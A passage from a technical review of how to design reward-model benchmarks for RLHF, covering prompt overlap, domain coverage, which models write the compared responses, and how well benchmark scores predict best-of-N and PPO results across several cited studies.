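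The starting point is also unrealistic, because a benchmark that contains exactly the prompts used to optimize and judge the policy has the most extreme form of the second kind of overlap. Part of the decline may just come from losing an advantage that a real benchmark would never have.

Each prompt should be new but come from the same distribution as the prompts in the intended use. A developer with a log of user requests can set aside a random sample before training, remove near-duplicates of it from the training data and keep the sample private. Heavy filtering for quality makes the sample less representative, because real users also send vague and badly written requests. This advice is an inference from the experiments above, since nobody seems to have compared new prompts from the same source as the policy's prompts with equally new prompts from elsewhere.

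How closely the prompts need to match probably depends on how the reward model will be used. Malik and colleagues' benchmark consists largely of chat queries, yet its scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on tests that included school mathematics and trivia. A rough match may therefore be enough for filtering answers. Developers who plan to run PPO have more reason to use their own prompts.

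### Fresh votes and recycled tests

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, PPE, combines human preferences that closely match its intended use with public tests. The preferences are 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena. These votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 DPO training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 votes, and users of the same site judged the trained policies. The researchers made sure the other 1,000 training prompts, from MMLU-Pro and MATH, were not in the benchmark, but they don't mention doing the same for the 7,000. If they drew the two samples independently, more than 2,000 prompts are probably in both. Their correlation of 0.77 therefore comes from an unusually close match, and a developer with different users should expect a lower one.

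The great advantage of this source is that Frick and colleagues can collect new votes at any time to replace any leaked prompts and add newer models' responses. They would then have to check that the new set also predicts policy quality.

The correctness part reuses five public tests: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus and IFEval. Malik and colleagues object that developers also use these tests to evaluate the final policy. A developer who picks a reward model for its accuracy on MATH questions can't then use MATH as an independent test of the policy. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is a real possibility and note that anyone can add other tests with checkable answers. Adding tests helps only if developers don't later use the same ones to evaluate the policy.

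The objection doesn't affect the 0.77, because human votes decided that outcome. It does matter when the outcome is a set of test scores, as Malik and colleagues' own data show. Leaving out the three deliberately bad reward models, 14 remain for which they published both benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. The correlations with best-of-16 work out as follows:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
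|---|---|
| PPE, correctness part | 0.85 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 |

PPE, the benchmark with recycled prompts, comes out ahead. But two of the seven tests behind the best-of-16 results, MATH and IFEval, are also in PPE. This overlap is useful if a developer wants to do well on those tests, though it is a reason to discount PPE's 0.85 if the goal is a generally better policy. With 14 closely related models, the 95% intervals for PPE (0.58 to 0.95) and RewardBench 2 (0.18 to 0.88) also overlap widely.

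### Choosing prompts by disagreement

Instead of fixing the prompts in advance, a designer can let the reward models' scores determine which ones to use. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the cases on which two reward models disagree most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and two responses to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

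|(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|.

If A gives the responses 0.9 and 0.3 while B gives them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)|, or 0.9. For each pair of models, Claude Sonnet 4 picks the better response in the ten cases with the largest discrepancy. Ten reward models form 45 pairs, so the judge decides only 450 cases. Comparing every pair of the five responses to each of the 1,000 prompts would have taken 10,000 decisions. A Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking.

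The ranking differs a lot from that of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table, came last and agreed with the judge in only 24.9% of its cases. That figure should be compared with an average close to 50%, because when two reward models prefer different responses, the judge can agree with only one of them. The average for these ten models is 49.9%. A low figure means that the judge usually prefers the other model's response in the cases where the two disagree most sharply. It is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary prompts.

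Luo and colleagues found that the ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and responses. On a subset of 200 cases, Claude agreed with the majority verdict of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. But a stable ranking can still be consistently biased. The rescaling depends on each model's highest and lowest scores, so one extreme score shrinks the gaps between that model's other scores. The method will then tend to select cases on which the rival model is most confident, which probably puts the model with the extreme score at a disadvantage.

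It is also unclear how well the prompts represent real use. Luo and colleagues took them from six public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them into more varied and complex versions to reduce contamination. If the paraphrase experiment is right, such changes could weaken the link with PPO results. But sharp disagreements may be a good way to find the overrated responses that PPO exploits. Luo and colleagues trained no policies, so it is unknown which effect is larger. Since the method needs no labels in advance, a developer could apply it to a private sample of user requests and check the resulting ranking against a few PPO runs.

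## Covering the domains the policy will be used in

A representative sample of user requests will include several kinds of task, such as conversation, code and mathematics. A reward model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so testing only the domain that is easiest to label is not enough. The designer has to decide which domains to test and how to combine the results.

### Category by category

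*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* checked this by dividing the RewardBench prompts into five categories. For each category, the researchers computed the proxies' accuracy and the normalised drop ratio, their measure of how well the resulting policies did. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two.

| Category of the policy's results | Best-of-N: accuracy in the same category | Best-of-N: accuracy in the other four | PPO: accuracy in the same category | PPO: accuracy in the other four |
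|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.557 to 0.682 | 0.349 | 0.192 to 0.611 |
| Chat Hard | 0.682 | 0.493 to 0.655 | 0.484 | 0.202 to 0.576 |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.456 to 0.646 | 0.527 | 0.371 to 0.459 |
| Mathematics | 0.610 | 0.244 to 0.343 | 0.145 | 0.185 to 0.313 |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.497 to 0.705 | 0.533 | 0.332 to 0.521 |

Under best-of-N, mathematics clearly needs its own test. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with mathematics results, and no other category had one above 0.343. Code accuracy was also the best predictor of code results, at 0.717. But chat accuracy predicted chat results worse than accuracy in any of the other four categories did, probably because many of RewardBench's chat pairs are easy. Almost any proxy will agree with the gold model on those pairs, so the proxies' chat accuracies differ too little to correlate well with results.

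The same-category figures are probably somewhat too high, because accuracy and policy results in each category come from the same prompts. Measuring accuracy on half of the mathematics prompts and policy results on the other half could separate the effect of the subject from that of the particular prompts.

Under PPO, same-category accuracy predicted results only slightly better than other-category accuracy did. Averaged over the five categories, the correlations were 0.408 and 0.380, compared with 0.645 and 0.519 under best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics hardly predicted PPO results on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.145.

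The researchers suggest that different types of prompts may influence each other during PPO. This is plausible, because best-of-N handles each prompt separately, whereas PPO adjusts one set of parameters for all of them. A habit that earns reward in chat could carry over to mathematics. If the researchers are right, the correlation should recover when policies are trained on mathematics prompts alone, but they don't test this. Their explanation also fits poorly with the results for code and safety, where the matching benchmark category was still the best predictor under PPO. Noise may be just as good an explanation. The overall PPO correlation differed between two runs of the experiment, and if results on mathematics vary a lot from run to run, no benchmark category could predict them well.

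### What the RewardBench 2 domains predict

Malik and colleagues made a similar comparison with 113 reward models, using best-of-16 sampling. Their benchmark has six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts): the rejected responses contain factual errors, often subtle ones deep in the text.
- Focus (495): the rejected responses answer a slightly different question. For a prompt about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one of them describes the long-term environmental effects.
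- Safety (450): the reward model must prefer the right decision about whether to comply with a request.
- Mathematics (183): one solution is correct and three are wrong.
- Precise instruction following (160): only one response obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u.
- Ties (102): several different answers are equally correct.

The outcome measure was performance on seven existing tests: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval+ for code, IFEval for instruction following, PopQA for factual recall, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, and AlpacaEval 2 for chat.

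Of the RewardBench 2 domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the average of the seven tests. Mathematics predicted the two mathematics tests and HumanEval+ especially well, which is useful because RewardBench 2 has no code domain. Focus and Ties had lower correlations. IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict than the other tests, but they also correlated less with those tests, so the benchmark may not be the cause.

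Malik and colleagues published both domain scores and best-of-16 averages for ten of their own reward models. From these one can calculate how well each domain predicts the average result:

| RewardBench 2 score | Correlation with average best-of-16 result, ten models |
|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.86 |
| Ties | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.66 |
| Safety | 0.42 |
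| Focus | 0.17 |
| Average of the six domains | 0.63 |

Results from ten closely related models can be misleading, and Ties looks better here than in the full set of 113. But two of the ten show how a domain average can rank models in the wrong order. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The one trained on Skywork's preference data averages 66.7 on the benchmark, and the one trained on Tulu's data averages 60.0. Under best-of-16 the order reverses, with the Skywork version at 50.0 and the Tulu version at 53.6. The Skywork version leads on the benchmark mainly because of Focus, where it is 34 points ahead, while on Factuality it is 7 points behind.

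Focus and Safety can still be useful despite their low correlation with the seven tests. None of those tests measures whether a policy refuses harmful requests, so a reward model gets no credit for judging refusals well. A competent policy rarely goes off topic, so its 16 answers will seldom contain the mistake that Focus tests for. A low correlation is a reason to drop a domain only if the seven tests cover everything the developer cares about.

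Noise also lowers the correlations for the smaller domains. On 160 prompts, a reward model with a true accuracy of 40% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 48%. The ten models' scores for precise instruction following span a similar range, from 31% to 45%. Differences between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all ten are scored on the same prompts.

How well one domain can stand in for another may also depend on using a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger policies, but these got so many answers right that the reward models had few wrong ones to rule out, and results on the seven tests did not correlate with one another.

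Sometimes the best predictor comes from a domain that looks irrelevant. Frick and colleagues judged their policies by the votes of chat users, yet mathematics was the most predictive of their five correctness tests. The correlation between their published accuracies and the policies' Arena Scores is 0.75 for mathematics and 0.16 for instruction following. Mathematics may predict better because it reflects a reward model's general capability, but with only nine reward models the result could also be chance.

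### Equally good answers

The Ties domain tests how a reward model scores questions with several correct answers, which ordinary accuracy can't measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one of the seven. The domain's score combines two checks: whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

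Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and blue at 3.0, 2.6 and 2.5, and the wrong answer, black, at 1.0. The correct scores differ by at most 0.5, and the lowest is 1.5 above black, so the model passes both checks. If it scored red at 6.0 instead, it would still rank every correct answer above black. But the correct scores would differ by as much as 3.5, so it would fail the second check.

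Under best-of-N, this failure doesn't lower the score on a test of correctness, because red is a right answer. Under PPO, the policy would get more reward for switching from blue to red than for switching from black to blue, and it could end up answering "red" every time. Best-of-16 results are therefore a poor way to judge whether Ties is worth including. A better test, which Malik and colleagues don't report, would measure how varied a policy's correct answers are after PPO.

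### Combining the domains

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so a Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's weaker categories may be more informative than its average. They divided their human-preference data into six overlapping categories, including hard prompts, easy prompts, coding and mathematics. They rescaled the scores in each category to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then took a quantile of each reward model's six scores, where quantile 0 is its worst category and quantile 1 its best. For nearly every metric, lower quantiles correlated better with the Arena Scores, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80.

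The rescaling is essential. All 21 leading models in Malik and colleagues' main table score lowest on RewardBench 2's precise instruction following domain because it is the hardest, so ranking models by their lowest raw score would ignore the other five domains.

To see why the weakest domain might matter, consider two reward models tested on four equally difficult domains:

| Reward model | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety | Mean | Lowest |
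|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 80% | 82% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| B | 88% | 88% | 56% | 88% | 80% | 56% |

In mathematics, reward model B is only a little better than a coin flip. Suppose this is because it gives high scores to solutions that sound confident, whether or not they are right. A policy trained with PPO can then collect reward on every mathematics problem by sounding confident, which is much easier to learn than solving more problems. The KL penalty may make this worse, because it favors changes that bring the most reward per nat of divergence, and a change of tone adds little divergence. The habit may also spread to other domains. Reward model A also makes errors, but it has no domain where reward is so easy to get.

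The case for looking at the weakest domain is less obvious under best-of-N. B's poor choices in mathematics affect only the mathematics answers. Its better choices elsewhere make up for them, so an average weighted by how often users ask for each kind of task seems the natural summary.

Frick and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, saying that during training a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. But they trained with DPO, so a weak domain would lead to badly chosen pairs on some prompts, and training would not expose more reward-model errors for the policy to exploit.

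The evidence is also weak. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 is about 0.29 to 0.96. The improvement over the paper's main figure of 0.77 is tiny compared with that range, and 0.80 is the highest value among many combinations of metric and quantile.

The ten RewardBench 2 models from the previous table allow a rough check on different data. After the same kind of rescaling, the lowest domain score correlates at 0.80 with the best-of-16 result across models, and the mean of the six domain scores correlates at 0.70. This points in the same direction, even though best-of-N gives a policy no opportunity to exploit the reward model's flaws. However, factuality alone correlates more strongly than either, and it is the lowest domain for both models trained only on Skywork's data. The minimum may do well here only because it happens to pick out the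 domain that matters. Publishing every domain score is safest, because developers can then weight the scores for their own use and look for weak spots before running PPO.

### A benchmark for cultural knowledge

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a specialized benchmark with 8,576 prompts in ten languages about customs, values, safety and idioms. Each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses. The researchers produced most of the rejected responses by giving language models reference material about the wrong culture, such as an American source for a question about China.

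CARB scores correlated more strongly with how well reward models selected responses than did scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench. Twenty reward models each chose among 16 responses from each of four policies on three tests of cultural and regional knowledge, which gives 12 correlations per benchmark. CARB's Spearman correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 and averaged 0.66, while M-RewardBench's ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 and averaged 0.27.

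The true gap is probably much smaller. A reward model's best-of-16 result doesn't depend on the benchmark it is compared with, yet the results differ between the paper's two tables. With Gemma 2 9B as the policy, on a test called BLEnD, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B comes 7th of 20 in the CARB table and last in the M-RewardBench table. If the results in the CARB table are correct, the average correlation for M-RewardBench is 0.49. M-RewardBench's ranking of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B as 16th of 20 is also odd. Elsewhere in the paper, this model scores 90.4% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, slightly more than the model in first place. Moving it to second would raise the average correlation to 0.58.

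Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They report an r² above 0.6 for CARB and below 0.1 for M-RewardBench. Again, one model has a large effect. Its M-RewardBench accuracy is 31%, well below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests a faulty test run, but its policy received better ratings than most. Across 15 of the 17 reward models, the r² between M-RewardBench scores and BLEnD ratings is 0.02 with this model and 0.34 without it. For CARB, it is about 0.66 either way. CARB therefore still predicts the ratings better when this model is excluded, but M-RewardBench also has some predictive value.

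CARB and the outcome tests use different prompts, although MANGO, a collection of cultural facts, supplied some of the prompts for both CARB and GRPO training. GPT-4o's role is a bigger concern. It helped write and translate CARB's prompts, wrote some of the chosen responses, and graded the answers on two of the three outcome tests. A reward model that favors GPT-4o's style could therefore score well on CARB and also train policies that score well on those two tests. The third test, INCLUDE, has fixed correct answers and needs no judge. CARB's average correlation with INCLUDE results is 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the other two tests, so GPT-4o's grading doesn't seem to explain the result.

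### A benchmark for counseling

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers cognitive behavioral therapy, provides weaker evidence for a specialized benchmark. It has 13,893 prompts from 118 counseling cases, each six sessions long, with summaries of what the client said earlier. The chosen response is the counselor's original reply. Language models wrote the rejected responses and were told to include a subtle fault of a kind that therapy clients have complained about, such as judging the client or not listening.

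To measure downstream performance, the reward models chose among 16 replies that each of four policies gave to a separate set of prompts. PRMB's ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with their downstream ranking, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2, which has no counseling domain. The published p-values (0.036 and 0.067) imply that only nine reward models were tested. With so few, swapping two adjacent models in one benchmark's ranking can be enough to close the gap. The data therefore can't establish which benchmark predicts better, although Zhou and colleagues call PRMB the more reliable predictor.

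The outcome measure, BERTScore, also favors PRMB. It uses a language model's internal representations of words to compare a text with a reference, which is again a counselor's reply. The prompts are new, but both the benchmark and the outcome measure favor reward models that prefer text resembling what the counselor wrote. A reply can be good therapy in quite different words, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is appropriate. Some of the cases are synthetic, so the "counselor" is sometimes a language model.

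Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the benchmark's pairs, and their majority verdict matched the label in 96% of them. They could also have rated a similar number of the replies that the reward models selected, which would have given a better outcome measure because it would not depend on the original counselor's wording.

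## Choosing which models write the responses

With the prompts and domains settled, the designer needs right and wrong responses, and language models write nearly all of them. Three decisions about these models are easy to confuse:

- Pairing: whether the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt come from the same model.
- Pool: how many models supply responses across the whole benchmark.
- Policy: whether the policy that developers will train is in the pool.

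A benchmark that draws on 20 models can still take both responses to each prompt from the same model. The response sets behind the main evidence combine the three choices differently, so the results are hard to compare.

| Set of responses | Both responses from one model? | Models in the pool | Policy in the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness part | Yes | 4 | No, but an earlier version is |
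| PPE, human votes | No | 20 | No, but an earlier version is |
| RewardBench 2 | By rule, only in precise instruction following | 20 | No, but a later version is |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, single-model sets | Yes | 1 | In one of four sets |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o against a random mix | Rarely | More than 10 | No |

### The case for one model per prompt

Suppose a reward model's score is the quality it sees in a response plus a bonus that depends on which model wrote it. The gap between the two scores is then

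(quality of chosen − quality of rejected) + (bonus for chosen − bonus for rejected).

If one model wrote both responses, the second bracket is zero. Suppose a reward model scores a right answer 1.2 and a wrong one 0.9 for quality, then adds 0.5 to anything written by Llama. If Qwen wrote the right answer and Llama the wrong one, the scores are 1.2 and 1.4, and the reward model fails. If Llama wrote the right answer and Qwen the wrong one, the scores are 1.7 and 0.9, and it passes easily. If Llama wrote both, the scores are 1.7 and 1.4, and the gap of 0.3 comes only from quality.

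In best-of-N, all N candidates come from one policy, so a bonus for that policy's writing raises every score equally and doesn't affect the choice. Pairs from different models therefore test how the reward model compares one model's writing with another's, which best-of-N never uses. PPO may be different because the policy can drift toward whatever style the reward model favors, and same-model pairs could hide that preference.

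When paired responses come from different models, a reward model can also score above chance by identifying which model wrote each one, since some models are right more often than others. In one design, Kim and colleagues drew correct and incorrect mathematics solutions from a mixed pool. GPT-4o wrote 12.8% of the chosen solutions and 5.7% of the rejected ones, while DeepSeek-V2 wrote 5.2% and 11.3%. A scorer that used only the identity of the model behind each solution and each model's shares of chosen and rejected solutions would order about 61% of pairs correctly if the two models in each pair were drawn independently.

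Another of their designs makes it much easier to score well just by recognizing which model wrote a response. GPT-4o produced every chosen response by rewriting a human solution, but wrote only 3.2% of the rejected ones, so always preferring GPT-4o's responses would give an accuracy of about 98%. The best of the 14 reward models got 88.9% and the worst 42.8%, so they evidently don't fully use this shortcut, although some may use it a little.

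The correctness part of PPE is the clearest example of same-model pairing. Frick and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each generate 32 answers to each of up to 500 prompts per test, across five tests. They dropped prompts that a model always or never answered correctly, and most of those it answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. That left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The task closely resembles ranking a policy's own samples, and the model made the errors without being told to.

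Malik and colleagues say that a fair test of precise instruction following requires all four responses to a prompt to come from the same model. Each prompt asks for a good answer that also obeys a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. If a strong model answers very well without emojis and a weak one answers badly with them, it is debatable which response is better. Responses from one model are about equal in general quality, so whether they obey the constraint determines which is better. The researchers also dropped constraints that clearly damaged the answers, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

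### Reward models lean toward their own family

Reward models favor responses from the model family they were built on, though apparently not by much. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank the eight responses to each prompt. Because one model's responses might rank high simply by being better, they compared how different reward models ranked the same model's responses. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than the others did, and the same was true of Qwen and the Tulu family. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant.

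Training data also affects which responses a reward model favors. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favored Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did, probably because the Tulu data includes responses from a Tulu model. Among reward models trained on the same data, the bias toward the base model's family remained.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper, measured self-preference bias in 20 language models used to compare written answers. Eight favored their own outputs, nine disfavored them and three showed almost no bias. These models were prompted judges rather than trained reward models, so the proportions may not carry over. But a designer who wanted to correct for author bias would have to estimate its size and direction for every reward model. Comparing responses from the same model cancels any constant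 bias without an estimate.

The other common remedy is to draw responses from a large and varied pool of models, and Malik and colleagues cite their finding as a reason to do so. If Llama writes a tenth of the chosen responses and a tenth of the rejected ones, a reward model that favors Llama gains on some pairs and loses on others. These gains and losses mostly cancel out, but the bias still adds errors on individual pairs. Pairing responses from the same model removes those errors too.

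### Evidence against a general rule

Despite these arguments, same-model pairing may make little difference to how reward models rank against each other. Malik and colleagues built several versions of their factuality domain, some with all four responses to a prompt from one model and others with responses drawn at random from the whole pool. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. They chose random drawing, mainly for consistency with most of the other domains.

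The correlations of 0.85 are between versions of the benchmark, so they don't establish that both versions predict policy quality equally well. If one version correlates at 0.87 with policy quality and at 0.85 with a second version, the second version's correlation with policy quality could mathematically be anywhere from 0.48 to almost 1. A value near the bottom of that range is unlikely, but a difference of 0.1 between the versions would be easy to miss. The finding is still good evidence that mixed authorship doesn't badly distort factuality scores.

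Taking both right and wrong answers from the same model also makes some items hard to build. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one wrong answer, but only a 21% chance of including at least three, the number that RewardBench 2 uses. The prompts that remain are the ones on which that model is unreliable, so a stronger model would leave a different set.

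Bad responses are especially hard to collect for safety prompts. Malik and colleagues found that most recent models handled the harmful requests correctly, so they needed a pool of 12 models to get enough failures. The pool included Dolphin, a model with deliberately weak safeguards, and they also had to use system prompts that made other models respond badly. Using only one model for each prompt would have excluded many requests that a safety test should cover.

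Frick and colleagues' results don't favor the same-model part of PPE. Average accuracy on its five correctness tests has a correlation of 0.60 (calculated from their published figures) with the Arena Scores of the DPO-trained policies, while the votes on pairs from different models gave the headline correlation of 0.77. However, the votes are more like the outcome being predicted, and with only nine reward models the gap could be chance.

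### One model or many across the benchmark

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of pool size more directly. They kept the chosen responses fixed and took the rejected ones from a single model or a random mix of models. The table gives the r² between reward models' accuracy and γ, the degree of overoptimization, for each of their two policies.

| Source of the rejected responses | GPT-4o chosen, MetaMATH policy | GPT-4o chosen, Llama 3 policy | Human chosen, MetaMATH policy | Human chosen, Llama 3 policy |
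|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.497 | 0.399 | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.683 | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.752 | 0.544 | 0.247 | 0.196 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.703 | 0.546 | 0.329 | 0.289 |
| Random mix | 0.820 | 0.601 | 0.252 | 0.216 |

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the random mix gave the highest r² for both policies. A second random draw gave 0.819 instead of 0.820 for the MetaMATH policy, so the result doesn't depend on the particular draw.

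A benchmark that takes its errors from only one model can rank reward models wrongly. The reward model Math-Shepherd preferred the correct solution in 25.9% of the pairs with an error by Gemma, but in 67.4% of those with an error by Qwen. Beaver, another reward model, scored 47.2% and 35.7%. Beaver would therefore rank higher on a benchmark built on Gemma's errors, and Math-Shepherd on one built on Qwen's. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses from the MetaMATH policy, Math-Shepherd's choices were correct on 37.4% of problems and Beaver's on 29.6%, so Qwen's errors gave the right order. On the random mix, the two scored 48.2% and 48.0%, so mixing avoided a seriously wrong ranking but didn't identify the better model.

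The advantage of the mix is less certain than the first two columns suggest. With human-written chosen responses, which are much shorter than the models' responses, Qwen and DeepSeek each did better alone than the mix. All the correlations with human-written chosen responses are weak, so variety among the rejected responses can't make up for a bad mismatch with the chosen ones. With 14 reward models, the 95% interval for an r² of 0.820 is about 0.52 to 0.94, which includes three of the four single-source results. The comparison is firmer than this interval implies because the same reward models were used throughout, but Mixtral alone did nearly as well as the mix.

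Kim and colleagues also tried designs in which GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong solutions, but these did badly. One compared three correct versions of a solution with three incorrect ones and had an r² of 0.408 with γ for the MetaMATH policy. Replacing the incorrect versions with solutions from three randomly chosen models raised r² to 0.678. This increase doesn't clearly count against same-model pairing, because each group of three GPT-4o versions was a single solution rewritten in different styles, so the replacement introduced independent errors as well as new authors. Several separate attempts by GPT-4o would have made a fairer comparison.

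### Responses from the policy itself

It seems natural to build the benchmark from the policy's own responses, since the reward model will score them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested this by replacing RewardBench's responses with those of one model at a time. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and measured the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio.

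| Source of all responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation under best-of-N and the highest under PPO. The PPO correlation varied too much between runs for its 0.038 advantage over the original mix to be reliable. The researchers conclude that sampling from the policy may not be necessary, and that how highly the gold model ranks the responses matters more than which model wrote them.

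This is fair evidence against insisting on the policy's own responses, but it has little bearing on same-model pairing. All ten reward models have the same Llama base, so any bias toward Llama's writing was probably similar in the gold model and the proxies. Pairing responses from different models could therefore hardly cause the disagreements between them that same-model pairing is meant to prevent. The experiment also changes the pairing and the pool together, because a single model wrote every response in each replacement set.

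Other results support the conclusion for best-of-N. Kim and colleagues' random mix came from a pool of models that included neither of their policies, yet accuracy on the mix had an r² of 0.820 with γ for one of the policies. The correctness part of PPE contains no responses from Malik and colleagues' policy, but it had a correlation of 0.85 with their best-of-16 results, though the overlap in tests may have raised that figure.

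Responses about as good as the policy's may still make a better benchmark than responses from a much stronger model. In an analogous experiment on reward-model training, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared a reward model trained on pairs written by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with one trained on pairs written by the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labeled both sets. After reinforcement learning, the policy had a win rate of 26.8% with the first reward model and 22.4% with the second. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but brought no gain on HealthBench, a medical test. Telling two weak answers apart seems to take a somewhat different skill from telling two excellent ones apart, and this difference would presumably affect benchmarks too.

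### When the policy changes during training

Under PPO and similar methods, samples from the starting policy can also go out of date. The best evidence comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They wanted to know whether samples taken before a training run can predict the effect of changing the reward model. They measured "rent", which is a response's score from the original reward model minus its gold reward, or roughly how much that reward model overrates it. Their forecast is

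change in rent ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(rent, new reward − old reward),

where Cov is the covariance across the policy's responses to one prompt and κ is a constant that depends on the training. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give two responses, with rents of 1 and 0, and the new reward model raises the score of the first by 0.4 and leaves the second alone. The covariance is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. It is positive, so the new reward model should lead to more overrated responses.

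Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from six versions of a small policy and recorded their forecasts before starting 54 training runs. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by actual effect on rent. By step 200, the ranking still held for real upgrades but had reversed for the reward models that the researchers had deliberately altered. In further analysis, they linked the reversal to how far the policy had moved. When they sampled again partway through training, some of the incentives had grown or changed sign.

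Their method is the nearest thing to a direct test of using the policy's own responses, though it compares versions of one reward model on one small policy family, so it doesn't test benchmark design. It suggests taking the policy's responses from more than one stage of training. A developer who has run PPO before could include responses from checkpoints of that run.

Two other papers from 2026 are compatible with this advice but can't separate the effect of response source from other causes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compared reward models by how much they improved a policy under policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted the gains far better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with the gains. The paper attributes this to the prompts, but the two sets also have different responses.

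*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also from 2026, compared language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges did better on a fixed test, but the immediate ones produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reversal could be due to a shift in the policy's responses during training, the gold model's preferences, or differences in how the two kinds of judge were trained.

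### One model per prompt, many models overall

A benchmark can take both responses to a prompt from the same model and still use a varied pool of models across prompts. Kim and colleagues varied the source of the rejected responses across the whole benchmark, and almost all of their pairs had two different authors. Their result is a reason to avoid taking every error from one model, but it doesn't require the two responses to a given prompt to have different authors.

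PPE already combines the two ideas with four models. A designer could extend its method as follows:

1. Choose perhaps eight models from several families, with abilities around the policy's level, and include the policy if possible.
2. Assign each prompt to one model at random and sample 32 responses.
3. Keep the prompts with enough right and wrong responses, and reassign the others to a different model.
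4. Draw the chosen and rejected responses from that one model.
5. Publish accuracy for each source model as well as the average, so that a case like Math-Shepherd's is visible.

Reassigning prompts to other models in step 3 keeps more of the very easy and very hard ones, since a weaker model may fail where a stronger one always succeeds. If no single model produces both successful and failed responses to a prompt, as with many safety requests, using responses from different models is better than dropping the prompt.

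No published study appears to have tested this combination against another design built from the same prompts. The test would need few new responses. If four models each answered the same 500 prompts 32 times, the resulting 64,000 responses could supply pairs written by one model or two, and pools drawn from one model or all four. Comparing each version's scores with best-of-64 results for a few dozen reward models would show which version best predicts performance in filtering. The reward models would need to come from several families, because those built on the same base model are likely to share an author bias.

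## Matching right and wrong answers in length, style and quality

Even when one model writes both answers to a prompt, the right answer may be longer or tidier than the wrong one. A reward model that prefers long or tidy answers will then score well without judging correctness. If the wrong answers are longer, a preference for length will lower a reward model's score even when it judges correctness well. In both cases the benchmark partly measures something that may have little to do with how the reward model will rank a policy's answers.

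### Short human solutions against long wrong answers

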